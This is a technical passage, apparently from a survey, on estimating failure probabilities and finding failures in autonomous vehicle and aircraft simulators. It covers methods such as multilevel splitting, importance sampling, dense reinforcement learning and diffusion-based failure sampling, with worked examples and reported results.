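### Estimating from a surrogate

The cross-entropy method needs a cost that shows how close a run came to failure, but some systems return only pass or fail. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, designed a method for this case. They fit a Gaussian process to the results and pass its output through a logistic function, which turns it into a predicted chance of failure $\hat{f}(\mathbf{x})$ between 0 and 1. In each round the algorithm chooses three new inputs to simulate:

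1. The first is where the surrogate is most uncertain, to look for unknown failures.
2. The second is near the predicted boundary between passes and failures. The algorithm finds it by maximising $\hat{f}(1-\hat{f})$, which peaks at $\hat{f}=0.5$, plus a bonus for uncertainty.
3. The third is a random draw from the disturbance model, restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure. This approximates the ideal proposal.

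The first two choices initially favour likely inputs, but this preference fades so that the search eventually covers the whole space. For a deterministic system, the algorithm then estimates the failure probability from the surrogate alone. It evaluates the surrogate on a 500 by 500 grid and adds up the probability of the points where the surrogate predicts failure. For a random system, it estimates the failure probability from the real results, using self-normalised weights.

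Moss and colleagues tested the method on three two-dimensional problems with known answers, two of which had separate failure regions. They compared it with plain Monte Carlo and with *population Monte Carlo*, which adapts its proposal over many rounds, and gave each of these two methods 252,500 runs. They report that their method gave more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer runs.

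They also applied it to a neural network that detects runways in camera images from a flight simulator. The two inputs were the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and a failure occurred when the network missed the runway. The true failure probability is unknown, so the estimate can't be checked against it. At the time, the method was supplementing the US certification process for the machine-learning parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

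An estimate from the surrogate includes all of the surrogate's mistakes, and more grid points don't correct them. In the drift example, a boundary at 15.5 instead of 16 would raise the estimate by two-thirds. The grid, like systematic search, is practical only for very few inputs. The surrogate can instead be used only to choose the proposal, while the real simulator is used to determine which runs fail. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes this common arrangement. A mistake in the surrogate then usually means that more runs are needed, though it can still make the proposal miss a kind of failure entirely.

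### Proposals for many inputs

Small errors in a proposal compound when there are many inputs. If an input has no effect on failure but its fitted mean is wrong by 0.1 standard deviations, the average squared weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.01}$, or about 1%. With 16 such inputs the increase is 17%, and with 500 the average squared weight is about 150 times as large. Chan and Kroese, in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, warn that this degeneracy in the weights can make the cross-entropy estimate unreliable. They propose a variant whose performance doesn't get worse as the number of inputs grows, and illustrate it on a problem from financial risk management. Multilevel splitting doesn't use a fitted distribution.

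Another approach is to fit fewer numbers. A normal distribution over 500 inputs needs about 125,000 numbers for its covariance, which describes how the inputs vary together. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses mixtures in which each part varies freely in only a few directions. With five directions, each part's covariance needs about 2,500 numbers. This suits the drift example, where only one direction matters, but the proposal has to include the right directions.

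A proposal may also need a more flexible shape. One wide normal distribution can cover failures on both sides of the drift example, but most of its runs end in the middle without failing. With a standard deviation of 16 for the final position, about a third of the runs fail, and reaching a 10% error takes about 1,750 runs, compared with 450 for the mixture. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a *normalising flow*, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one and can run in reverse. It searches for a proposal in the simple space, where a single region can correspond to separate failures in the original space. The paper reports better performance than importance sampling in the original space, including in simulations of autonomous racing and of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

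*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two flexible methods to commercial software for an autonomous truck. The disturbances are errors in where the truck perceives other vehicles. One method is adaptive stress testing, and the other generates failures with a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Both found failures where plain Monte Carlo had found none. *Principal component analysis*, which finds the main directions in which data vary, then identified a pattern of sensor error common to the failures.

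These results concern finding and explaining failures. Estimating a failure probability would also require an importance weight for each run, which depends on the density of the diffusion model's output, and that density is hard to calculate. Plain Monte Carlo found no failures of the truck, so it could not confirm such an estimate.

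## Splitting and step-by-step importance sampling

A fitted proposal has to be roughly right for every input, and small errors multiply as runs get longer. Two other methods avoid fitting one distribution to whole disturbance sequences. *Multilevel splitting* moves a population of runs towards failure through a series of easier targets. *State-dependent importance sampling* chooses a new proposal at every time step, based on how likely the system is to fail from its current state.

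### Multilevel splitting

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use an adaptive version of splitting that sets its own targets. The tester chooses what fraction of the runs to keep each time. If it is a tenth, the method works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ sequences from the disturbance model and simulate them.
2. Sort the runs by cost. The cost that separates the best tenth from the rest becomes the new level.
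3. Replace the other nine-tenths with copies of the survivors.
4. Make random changes to the copies, without letting any cost rise above the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply the fractions.

In the drift example, ignoring random error, the levels are final positions of 5.1, 9.3, 12.4 and 14.9, followed by the threshold of 16. At each of the first four levels, a tenth of the runs pass. About 0.32 of the last population reaches 16, so the estimate is $0.1^4 \times 0.32$, or 3.2 in 100,000.

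With levels $\epsilon_1 > \epsilon_2 > \dots > \epsilon_K$, where $\epsilon_K$ is the failure threshold and $\epsilon_0 = \infty$, the general formula is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(c(\mathbf{x}) < \epsilon_k \mid c(\mathbf{x}) < \epsilon_{k-1}\big).$$

Any run that ends beyond 9.3 also ends beyond 5.1, so the events are nested and the product follows from the definition of conditional probability. Corso and colleagues present this as an assumption that the failure probability can be computed as a Markov chain, but no such assumption is necessary.

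The algorithm uses Markov chains only in step 4, through *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). It adds a little noise to a sequence $\mathbf{x}$ and simulates the result, $\mathbf{x}'$. If the cost is above the level, it keeps the old sequence. Otherwise it accepts the new one with probability $\min(1, p(\mathbf{x}')/p(\mathbf{x}))$. At the level of 9.3, for example, it rejects any change that moves a run's end from 10 to 8.5. It accepts a move to 11 with a probability of 82% if the sum of the squared gusts rises by 0.4. Simulated annealing has a similar rule, but its acceptance probability depends on the cost. Here the cost only sets a limit, and the ratio of densities keeps the population consistent with the disturbance model.

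Splitting needs about 140,000 simulations to reach an error of 10% in the drift example, if each copy undergoes ten changes and these are enough to make the copies independent. Plain Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million, and the cross-entropy method needs about 3,450, including those for fitting. Splitting is therefore a poor choice when a simple distribution fits the failures well. It is more useful when nobody knows what shape the failures form, because it needs neither a formula for the proposal distribution nor importance weights.

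It also works well for very rare failures, because a failure ten times rarer adds only one level. On the same assumptions, a failure probability of one in 100 million takes about 460,000 simulations instead of ten billion. The simulator still has to be fast. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that sampling methods of this kind assume a simulation model that takes little compute to run.

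#### When the copies don't spread

The savings depend on *mixing*, which is how quickly the random changes make a copy differ from its original. If the copies in the drift example never changed, the whole population would soon be duplicates of the best original run. With 1,000 runs, the best typically ends near 13, so the search would never reach 16.

A misleading cost can do more harm, because the search may appear to have worked. Suppose the vehicle also fails if its first gust is −4 or lower, perhaps because the gust tears off a sensor. This doubles the failure probability to 6.3 in 100,000. The cost is still 16 minus the final position unless such a gust occurs, so it doesn't reflect how close the first gust is to −4.

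With 1,000 runs, there is a 3% chance that the first population contains such a gust. In the other 97% of searches, the survivors have wind from the opposite side, and small changes almost never give them a first gust of −4, so the estimate comes out near 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value. In the remaining 3%, the run with the gust survives every cut and its descendants take over the population, so the estimate is about one in 1,000, or 16 times too high. The average over all searches is correct, but hardly any single search comes close to it. If a tester repeated the whole search ten times, they would see nothing wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases.

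Norden and colleagues describe splitting as unbiased, citing a mathematical analysis of an idealised case. They add that mixing and the number of runs limit which kinds of failure it finds.

#### OpenPilot on a simulated highway

They applied the method to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system made by Comma AI, with which they had no connection. In each run, OpenPilot drove one of six vehicles for up to ten seconds on a simulated highway. The disturbances were the weather, the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other five. They scored each run by its shortest time to collision and counted it as a failure if this fell below 0.1 seconds, so the failures include some very near misses.

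About one run in 10,000 failed, or one failure in 1,250 miles. With 450 runs in the starting population, splitting had as little as a tenth of the variance of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of simulations. Plain Monte Carlo was better for events more common than one in 1,000. The reference value came from about 160,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, which would contain only about 16 failures. It therefore has an error of about 25%, too large to rule out a moderate bias in the splitting estimate.

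Splitting produces a set of failures but no distribution from which to draw more. Norden and colleagues therefore fitted a normalising flow to these failures and used it as the proposal for importance sampling. This reduced the variance a hundredfold compared with plain Monte Carlo, even when plain Monte Carlo got extra runs to match those spent on splitting. However, the flow can also miss failures that splitting missed.

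The failures fell into four groups, according to whether there was direct sun or rain and whether the vehicles' speeds differed a little or a lot. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported that the position of the car ahead was uncertain. The planning software used that warning poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either part alone would not have exposed this failure. Some of these crashes might not occur on the road, because the simulator did not model the radar that most cars with OpenPilot use.

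### Bridges instead of hard levels

The hard levels in splitting waste information. Above the level every change is forbidden, and below it the cost has no effect on which changes the algorithm accepts. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace each level with a gradual penalty. If failures have a cost of zero or less, the intermediate distributions are proportional to

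$$\rho_k(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})\, e^{-\beta_k \max(c(\mathbf{x}),\,0)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the disturbance model, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the disturbance model restricted to failures. In the drift example, setting $\beta = 0.5$ is nearly the same as giving every gust a mean of 0.5. The algorithm chooses each new $\beta$ using the runs it already has.

With a smooth penalty, the random changes can follow the gradient of the cost towards failure. Sinha and colleagues use *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats a sequence like a rolling ball and can move it a long way in one step.

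Without hard levels, there are no kept fractions to multiply. The algorithm instead estimates how much the total mass $Z_k$ of the distribution shrinks at each stage:

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\big[\sqrt{\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}/\rho_{k}}\,\big]}.$$

Each ratio's numerator is an average over runs from the earlier distribution, and its denominator is an average over runs from the later one. The estimated failure probability is the product of these ratios and the share of the final runs that fail. The estimate is accurate only if neighbouring distributions overlap, so the method trains normalising flows that map each distribution to roughly the same standard normal shape. This mapping also helps the random changes mix.

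Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error over ten trials, relative to the true failure probability. For the two racing drivers, the error includes only the scatter between trials, because the true probabilities are uncertain.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge |
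|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing driver A | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing driver B | about 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The rocket has to land within 15 metres of a target despite a sequence of gusts described by 100 numbers. Splitting did well on this problem, but it barely improved on plain Monte Carlo for the racing drivers and did worse on the car on a hill. That car's controller came with a formal proof that the car would always reach its goal if it started at rest. Sinha and colleagues varied the starting speed very slightly, which produced failures in a thin, irregular region where the copies mixed poorly.

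The number of inputs can't explain these results, since the racing problem has 24 inputs and the car on a hill only two. Corso and colleagues expect splitting to scale better than the cross-entropy method. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reviews research on testing automated driving and reports what practitioners think of it. One method it covers learns a distribution of traffic scenarios from real data. It then estimates the failure probability by *subset simulation*, another name for the splitting approach, and uses an adaptive form of MCMC to generate increasingly dangerous scenarios. Practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but named scenarios with many inputs as the key limitation. Splitting can scale better than the cross-entropy method and still struggle with real traffic.

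Neural bridge sampling also needs the simulator to return the gradient of the cost as well as its value. The racing simulator couldn't provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a Gaussian process fitted to its results. A tester can do the same for any black-box simulator, but the quality of the search then depends partly on the quality of the surrogate.

### Adjusting each step to the current state

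A proposal fixed for the whole run does not adjust to the state the run has reached. In the drift example, a mean gust of 1 is a good choice at the start, but it is too strong if the vehicle has reached 12 halfway through, and too weak if it has only reached 4. A state-dependent proposal sets the mean gust according to the current position.

Let $V(s)$ be the chance that a run now in state $s$ will end in failure if all later disturbances come from the disturbance model. It is 1 when the run has ended in failure and 0 when the run has ended without one. Before the end, it is the average over the states $s'$ that the next disturbance may lead to:

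$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid s)}\big[V(s')\big].$$

This is a *Bellman equation*, like the one behind deep Q-networks, but it averages over disturbances instead of choosing the best one. The ideal proposal makes each disturbance more or less likely according to how it changes the chance of failure:

$$q^*(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{V(s')}{V(s)}.$$

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula for traffic. Each step has an importance weight of $V(s)/V(s')$. Multiplying these weights along a failing run cancels everything except $V$ at the start, which is the failure probability. A single run would therefore give the exact answer, as with the ideal proposal for whole sequences. If the simulator also draws random numbers of its own, the terms no longer cancel exactly.

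Halfway through the drift example, $V$ is about 0.0023 at position 8 and about 8 in a billion at position 0. The ideal proposal therefore avoids drifting back towards 0. It gives the next gust a mean of 1.6 from position 4, 1.1 from position 8 and 0.66 from position 12. The trained adversary that divides the remaining distance by the number of gusts left behaves similarly, but it always picks the same gust in a given state. The ideal proposal picks gusts at random, so every run has a well-defined weight.

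In such a small problem, a computer can calculate $V$ backwards from the end. With one gust left, the chance of failure is 16% from position 15 and 2.3% from position 14. Averaging such values over the possible outcomes of the previous gust gives the chances with two gusts left, and so on back to the start. A traffic scene has too many states for a table, and a black box provides no equations, so testers must approximate $V$. They can learn it from simulated runs or calculate it for a surrogate, such as a simple formula for how a car follows the one ahead.

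If the approximation is poor, errors compound again, now with one error per time step. One remedy is to change the sampling distribution at very few steps. At steps that don't matter, disturbances are drawn from the original disturbance model, which multiplies the weight by exactly 1 and so adds no error.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In most traffic, nothing the surrounding cars do in the next tenth of a second affects whether there will be a crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, call a state *uncritical* if no possible disturbance would change the expected outcome. In practice, they identify critical states with a model that estimates the chance of a crash within about a second.

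The surrounding cars behave naturally until a state becomes critical. The same model then picks one car and one dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre, between 0.1% and 99.9%, and the remaining probability is divided among the natural alternatives. The importance weights correct for the changed probabilities.

The network has to learn which probabilities give the most precise estimate. Its reward for a run that ends in a crash is

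$$r(\mathbf{x}) = -\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\cdot\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q_b(\mathbf{x})},$$

where $q$ is the proposal in training and $q_b$ is the distribution that supplies the training runs. Any other run earns zero. The average reward equals minus the average squared weight of the crashes, so raising it lowers the variance of the estimate.

Crashes can only lower this reward, so a network that learns from its own runs can improve its score by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to weigh. Feng and colleagues observed that a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the training runs with a fixed policy, which performs the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time and otherwise follows natural traffic.

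The learning is called "dense" because the algorithm deletes the uncritical states from each run and joins the critical ones together, so information about a crash has fewer steps to travel. Feng and colleagues prove that this leaves the policy gradient correct on average and doesn't increase its variance. In a preliminary test, they trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible using the eight cars nearest the one under test. The algorithm deleted 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause more crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning, trained on all the steps, made no progress.

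The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
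| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The figures for trained traffic exclude training, which used 500 processor cores. But the same traffic also saved a factor of about 1,000 on a second driving model without further training.

On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that software added to its camera images. The reductions in these tests are much larger than in the simulations, but they apply to a simplified model of traffic, which Feng and colleagues used because even the accelerated tests would otherwise have needed about 10,000 laps. The simulations' reduction by a factor of about 1,000 to 2,000 is a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

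They also checked the two-lane estimate against 234 million simulated runs in natural traffic. The crash rate was 1.58 in ten million, so these runs produced about 37 crashes and the check has an error of around 16%. The weighted results agreed within that error, including those for different types of crash.

The trained traffic, like a fitted proposal, can miss a kind of failure. If the model of critical states leaves out a dangerous situation, the cars behave naturally there and a crash remains as rare as on the road. If half of all crashes on the two-lane highway were of this kind, the 91,000 tests would have less than a 1% chance of containing one, and the estimate would be half the true rate.

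Yang, Bai and colleagues warn that such underestimates occur when the surrogate's dangerous states don't include all those of the car under test. They therefore mix the proposals from several surrogates. The algorithm learns the best mixture during testing, and concentrates on manoeuvres where the surrogates' predictions are furthest from the car's behaviour. In simulated overtaking, this was more efficient than testing in natural traffic or using their group's earlier approach with one surrogate. The mixture still misses any dangerous state of the car under test that no surrogate has.

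### Sampling failures with diffusion models

Splitting produces a sample of failures distributed roughly as they would be in reality, and for some testers that sample matters more than the probability. A diffusion model can generate such a sample directly. It is a neural network that learns to remove increasing amounts of noise added to its training examples, and can then turn pure noise into new examples. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced *diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS), which applies this method to disturbance sequences. DiFS draws sequences from the model, simulates them, keeps those that came closest to failure and retrains the model on them. This loop resembles the cross-entropy method, but it replaces the normal distribution with a network that can represent several separate kinds of failure.

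*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* tested DiFS on a commercial autonomous truck, starting with 500 ordinary runs and keeping the 30% with the smallest miss distance. After two rounds of training with 500 runs each, 3.1% of 300 new runs ended in a collision. Plain Monte Carlo had produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts the natural rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, so DiFS made collisions at least 20 times more common. Adaptive stress testing reached 94.6%, but its failures all followed a similar pattern and were far less likely, with an average log-density of −2,870 compared with −1,491 for DiFS.

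The truck study had no natural failures for comparison, so it can't show whether DiFS found every kind of failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a problem in which plain Monte Carlo does find collisions. The diffusion model generated errors in a car's sensors in four traffic scenarios. Up to 21% of its samples led to a collision, and it beat the cross-entropy method in three of the four scenarios. It scored 0.80 for coverage of the failures found by plain Monte Carlo. The failures it missed were rare ones in which the vehicles moved sideways in unusual ways.

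## What simulator access each approach needs, and how large problems are divided

A diffusion model of failures only needs the simulator to run complete disturbance sequences and report the results. A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) also needs to read the simulator's state and return to it later. These differences can rule out a method, however efficient it is, when a tester has to use an existing simulator.

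The table shows what each family needs. It has two columns for importance sampling, because step-by-step methods need the state and the others don't.

| | Optimisation | Path planning | Reinforcement learning | Importance sampling on whole runs | Importance sampling step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a score at the end enough? | Yes | No | Only if it works from past disturbances | Yes | No |
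| Observation at each step | Not needed | Needed | Usually needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Reset to a stored state | Not needed | Needed, unless replay is exact | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only for some ways of learning the proposal |
| Exact replay | Not needed | Needed if the simulator can't restore states | Needed for tree search over seeds | Not needed | Not needed |
| Disturbance model | For likely failures only | For likely failures only | For likely failures only | Needed | Needed |
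| Randomness outside the search's control | Tolerable if the method models noise | Harmful | Tolerable for policies that see the state | Tolerable, but adds variance | Tolerable, but adds variance |
| Effect of longer runs | Search space grows exponentially | Branches get longer | Policy stays the same size, but credit is harder to assign | Errors in a fitted proposal accumulate | Errors accumulate at every altered step |

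Some methods need less simulator access than their column indicates. A recurrent policy can work without observations, Las Vegas tree search needs only the scores of unfinished runs, and an RRT can replay each branch instead of restoring a state. The backward RRT needs more access because it must start the simulator in situations that no run has reached.

### From a single score to full control

Suppose a driving simulator takes the accelerations of two other cars for each second of a 60-second run and returns only the shortest time to collision. The user cannot pause it during the run.

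All the optimisers still work. With 120 inputs, the tester would probably use control points to reduce the number. A thousand runs would take about 17 hours. The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting also work if the tester has a disturbance model. The simulator doesn't have to supply that model, since the tester chose the accelerations and can calculate their density.

Some reinforcement learning is also possible without the simulator's state. A tree search over past disturbances, or a recurrent policy that uses only its own past choices, can choose the disturbances for all 60 seconds before the run starts. Neither can react to what happens on the road, and each gets one score for 60 rounds of decisions. RRT, dense reinforcement learning and step-by-step importance sampling need the state.

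The tester is also limited to one score, such as time to collision, which doesn't show whether the car ran a red light. With a log of the positions and signals after each run, the tester could compute the robustness of other requirements without controlling the simulator during the run. Such logs would also make it possible to build a surrogate that predicts the course of a run, as ARIsTEO's does.

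If the simulator can pause every second, report the state and accept the next accelerations, the tester can train policies that react to the state, use a different proposal distribution in each state, and stop a run once its outcome is certain. The tester can also build an RRT, but must replay the simulation from the start to add each node. Adding 1,000 nodes spread evenly over the 60 steps takes about 30,500 simulated steps, or about 508 full runs. If the simulator could restore saved states, the same tree would take 1,000 steps, or about 17 runs.

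The most demanding kind of access lets the tester start the simulator from any state they choose, including the contents of the controller's memory. This allows the backward RRT, multiple shooting and calculations that cover every state in a grid.

### Simulators that don't repeat themselves

Replay and stored seeds work only if the same input always produces the same run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists safety validation among the techniques for which this is crucial, and gives physics calculations, rendering and concurrency as reasons why the same input can produce different runs in a simulator.

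Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios in two open-source driving simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive, were *flaky*, meaning that their results could change between identical runs. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), their earlier paper, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), had found about a third of CARLA scenarios potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure. The share varies with the set-up, and a search may produce more flaky runs than a benchmark does, because it looks for runs close to the boundary between passing and failing.

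How much harm this does depends on when the runs diverge. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes five CARLA runs with the same scenario and seed that produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, when the physics engine diverged. A search that stops at the first collision would not be affected by this. But *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even with the same seed, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports that CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same state. Both can change a run well before any collision.

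Noise can also make an optimiser keep runs that scored well only by chance, even though it doesn't replay branches. Suppose hidden noise shifts the final position in the drift example with a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 sequences whose gusts add up to 14, about 23 would end at 16 or beyond. Each would look like a counterexample, but would fail only 2.3% of the time when rerun.

Repeating each test helps but requires more simulation runs. The autopilot study ran every test case five times and counted the verdicts, but a sequence that fails 20% of the time would still pass all five runs 33% of the time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes combining the results of two simulators, because tests on which they agree should be less flaky. However, a tester who kept only those tests would lose any real failure that just one of the simulators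 can reproduce.

Noise in the simulator affects estimates of failure probability less, because they average over many runs. *Beyond Infraction Scores* treats every run as an independent draw, so the noise widens the error bars. Noise can still distort the estimate if it causes failures that have no counterpart on the road. A delay between two threads of the simulator may do this, whereas a pedestrian's random step represents something that happens in real traffic.

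Randomness can also come from the system under test. One case study in the delta-debugging paper uses a deterministic simulator, but the lift controller being tested assigns lifts with a genetic algorithm. Fixing the controller's seed has the same drawback as fixing a simulator's noise, because the search then covers only one case.

### Solving each road user separately

Even with full access, a scene can have too many states to search. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) studied a car turning left at a T-junction. They described each vehicle by its position, speed, lane and turn signal. With 15 values each for position and speed, a vehicle has 900 possible states. Two vehicles have 810,000 possible combinations of states, and five have about 590 trillion.

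They therefore divided a five-car scene into four pairs, each consisting of the car under test and one other car. For each pair $i$ they calculated $V_i$, the chance of a collision from each state, with the same Bellman recursion that underlies step-by-step importance sampling. A neural network then combines the four results:

$$V(s) \approx w_0(s)\,V_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\,V_i(s^{(i)}).$$

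Here $s^{(i)}$ is the part of the state that describes pair $i$. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the state, so the network can favour whichever car matters most at the moment. $V_{\text{base}}$ is a second estimate, learned from simulations of the whole scene, which is meant to correct for what the pairs leave out. (The 2021 survey by Corso and colleagues instead describes a correction added to a simple combination such as the mean or maximum.)

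At each step, each of the other drivers can do nothing unusual, speed up or slow down by a moderate or large amount, switch the turn signal, or change the intention to turn. These seven options give $7^4 = 2{,}401$ combinations for four drivers. The researchers let only one driver act at each step, which leaves 28 possibilities.

The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision and the average log-likelihood of the disturbances in those runs. Log-likelihoods closer to zero mean more likely disturbances.

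| Method | Two cars: collisions | Log-likelihood | Five cars: collisions | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Calculated chance of failure | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

In the five-car scene, collisions were about 200 times as common with the decomposition as with plain Monte Carlo, and the collisions it found were still fairly likely. The paper claims an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude over its importance sampling baselines. This is true for the cross-entropy method, but the improvement over equally likely disturbances was only threefold with two cars and sevenfold with five. The decomposition improves on that baseline mainly by finding likelier failures. If $V$ were exact, every run would fail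 from any start where failure is possible, so a failure rate of 22% shows that the approximation is rough.

In one of the collisions, a car signals a turn but drives straight on, and the car under test pulls out in front of it. A single driver causes this failure, so simulating the pair is enough to find it. Failures that need two drivers are harder to find. Suppose two separate winds act on the vehicle in the drift example, and neither can push it further than 10 alone, but together they can push it to 20. Each wind by itself has a failure probability of zero, so any weighted average of the two probabilities is also zero. Only $V_{\text{base}}$ could reveal the failure, and it has to learn from joint failures that turn up in simulations of the whole scene.

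Allowing only one driver to act at a time also excludes some failures that require drivers to act together. Two drivers can alternate every 0.18 seconds, the length of a step, but they can't both brake hard throughout the same second. The method also assumes that all randomness comes from the disturbances and that the state includes everything that affects the controller's next action. The study's controller, a set of driving rules, meets these conditions, but a commercial driving system with hidden memory might not.

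### Finding where perception matters

Cameras also make the problem larger, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, far too many to search directly. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) reduces the problem by first finding when the image can affect safety.

One method was tested on an automatic emergency brake that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles. The method first replaces the network with a version that is always right, then with one that is always wrong, and runs an ordinary falsification tool on both. If the car crashes even with perfect recognition, the network did not cause the crash. If the car stops safely even when recognition is always wrong, the network's mistakes seem harmless. The method examines the real network only in the remaining starting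 conditions, called the *region of uncertainty*, where the car is safe with perfect recognition but crashes when recognition is always wrong.

In the main experiment, the car approached a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres, and the camera mattered only beyond that range. To test the network, the researchers generated road images by varying the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They spread 1,000 samples evenly over the possible values and fitted a simple approximation to the network's outputs.

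AlexNet, an image-recognition network, tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road and recognise those in either lane. When the image was dim and the vehicle was in the middle, the car, starting at 27 mph from 45 metres away, crashed with a robustness of −23.9. Moving the vehicle to one side, where the network recognised it, raised the robustness to +9.1. Starting at 28 mph from 50 metres away, the car avoided a crash despite a recognition error. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than five metres away, but this made no difference because the radar covered that distance. A test of the networks alone would have counted all these errors equally.

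The method needs more access than a black-box search does, because the tester must be able to replace the network, run it separately, and generate images that match the simulated scene. In this experiment, the researchers defined the match between image and scene by hand.

It also assumes that the two artificial versions cover all the harm the real network can do. The survey describes the bad version as performing as poorly as possible, but a network that is always wrong isn't necessarily the most dangerous. For example, a brake controller might restart its calculations whenever an obstacle reappears. The radar triggers the brake in time if the camera never sees the obstacle, but if recognition flickers on and off, repeated restarts could delay braking enough to cause a crash. The method would miss that crash because it had already classed those starting conditions as harmless.

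Errors in two sensors can cause a similar gap. The calculation of the region assumed that the radar measured distances exactly. The region therefore excludes any start from which accurate radar would always prevent a crash, even if a radar error and a camera error together would cause one.

A second experiment used a driving simulator and a network trained to recognise cows. Most of the images the network got wrong led to a collision with the cow. But this experiment tested the network directly, without the two artificial versions, so it doesn't show how much work the region of uncertainty saves.

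### A white-box tool inside a black-box search

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) divided the work differently. They tested a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images taken once a second. The simulator was a black box, but the network, with inputs of only 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, was small enough to analyse from the inside.

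A disturbance was a change to each of the 128 pixels. Instead of choosing these changes individually, the search chose only their maximum size $\delta$ and whether to push the steering left or right. Marabou, a tool for verifying neural networks, then found the image change that pushed the steering furthest in that direction:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \big[g(x+\tilde{x}) - g(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to } |\tilde{x}_j| \le \delta \text{ for every pixel } j,$$

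where $x$ is the image, $\tilde{x}$ is the change and $g$ is the steering command. Marabou can say only whether some allowed change shifts the command by at least a given amount, so the algorithm ran ten such queries at a time with different amounts to narrow down the maximum. Adaptive stress testing then searched for the most likely sequence of these changes that took the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centre line.

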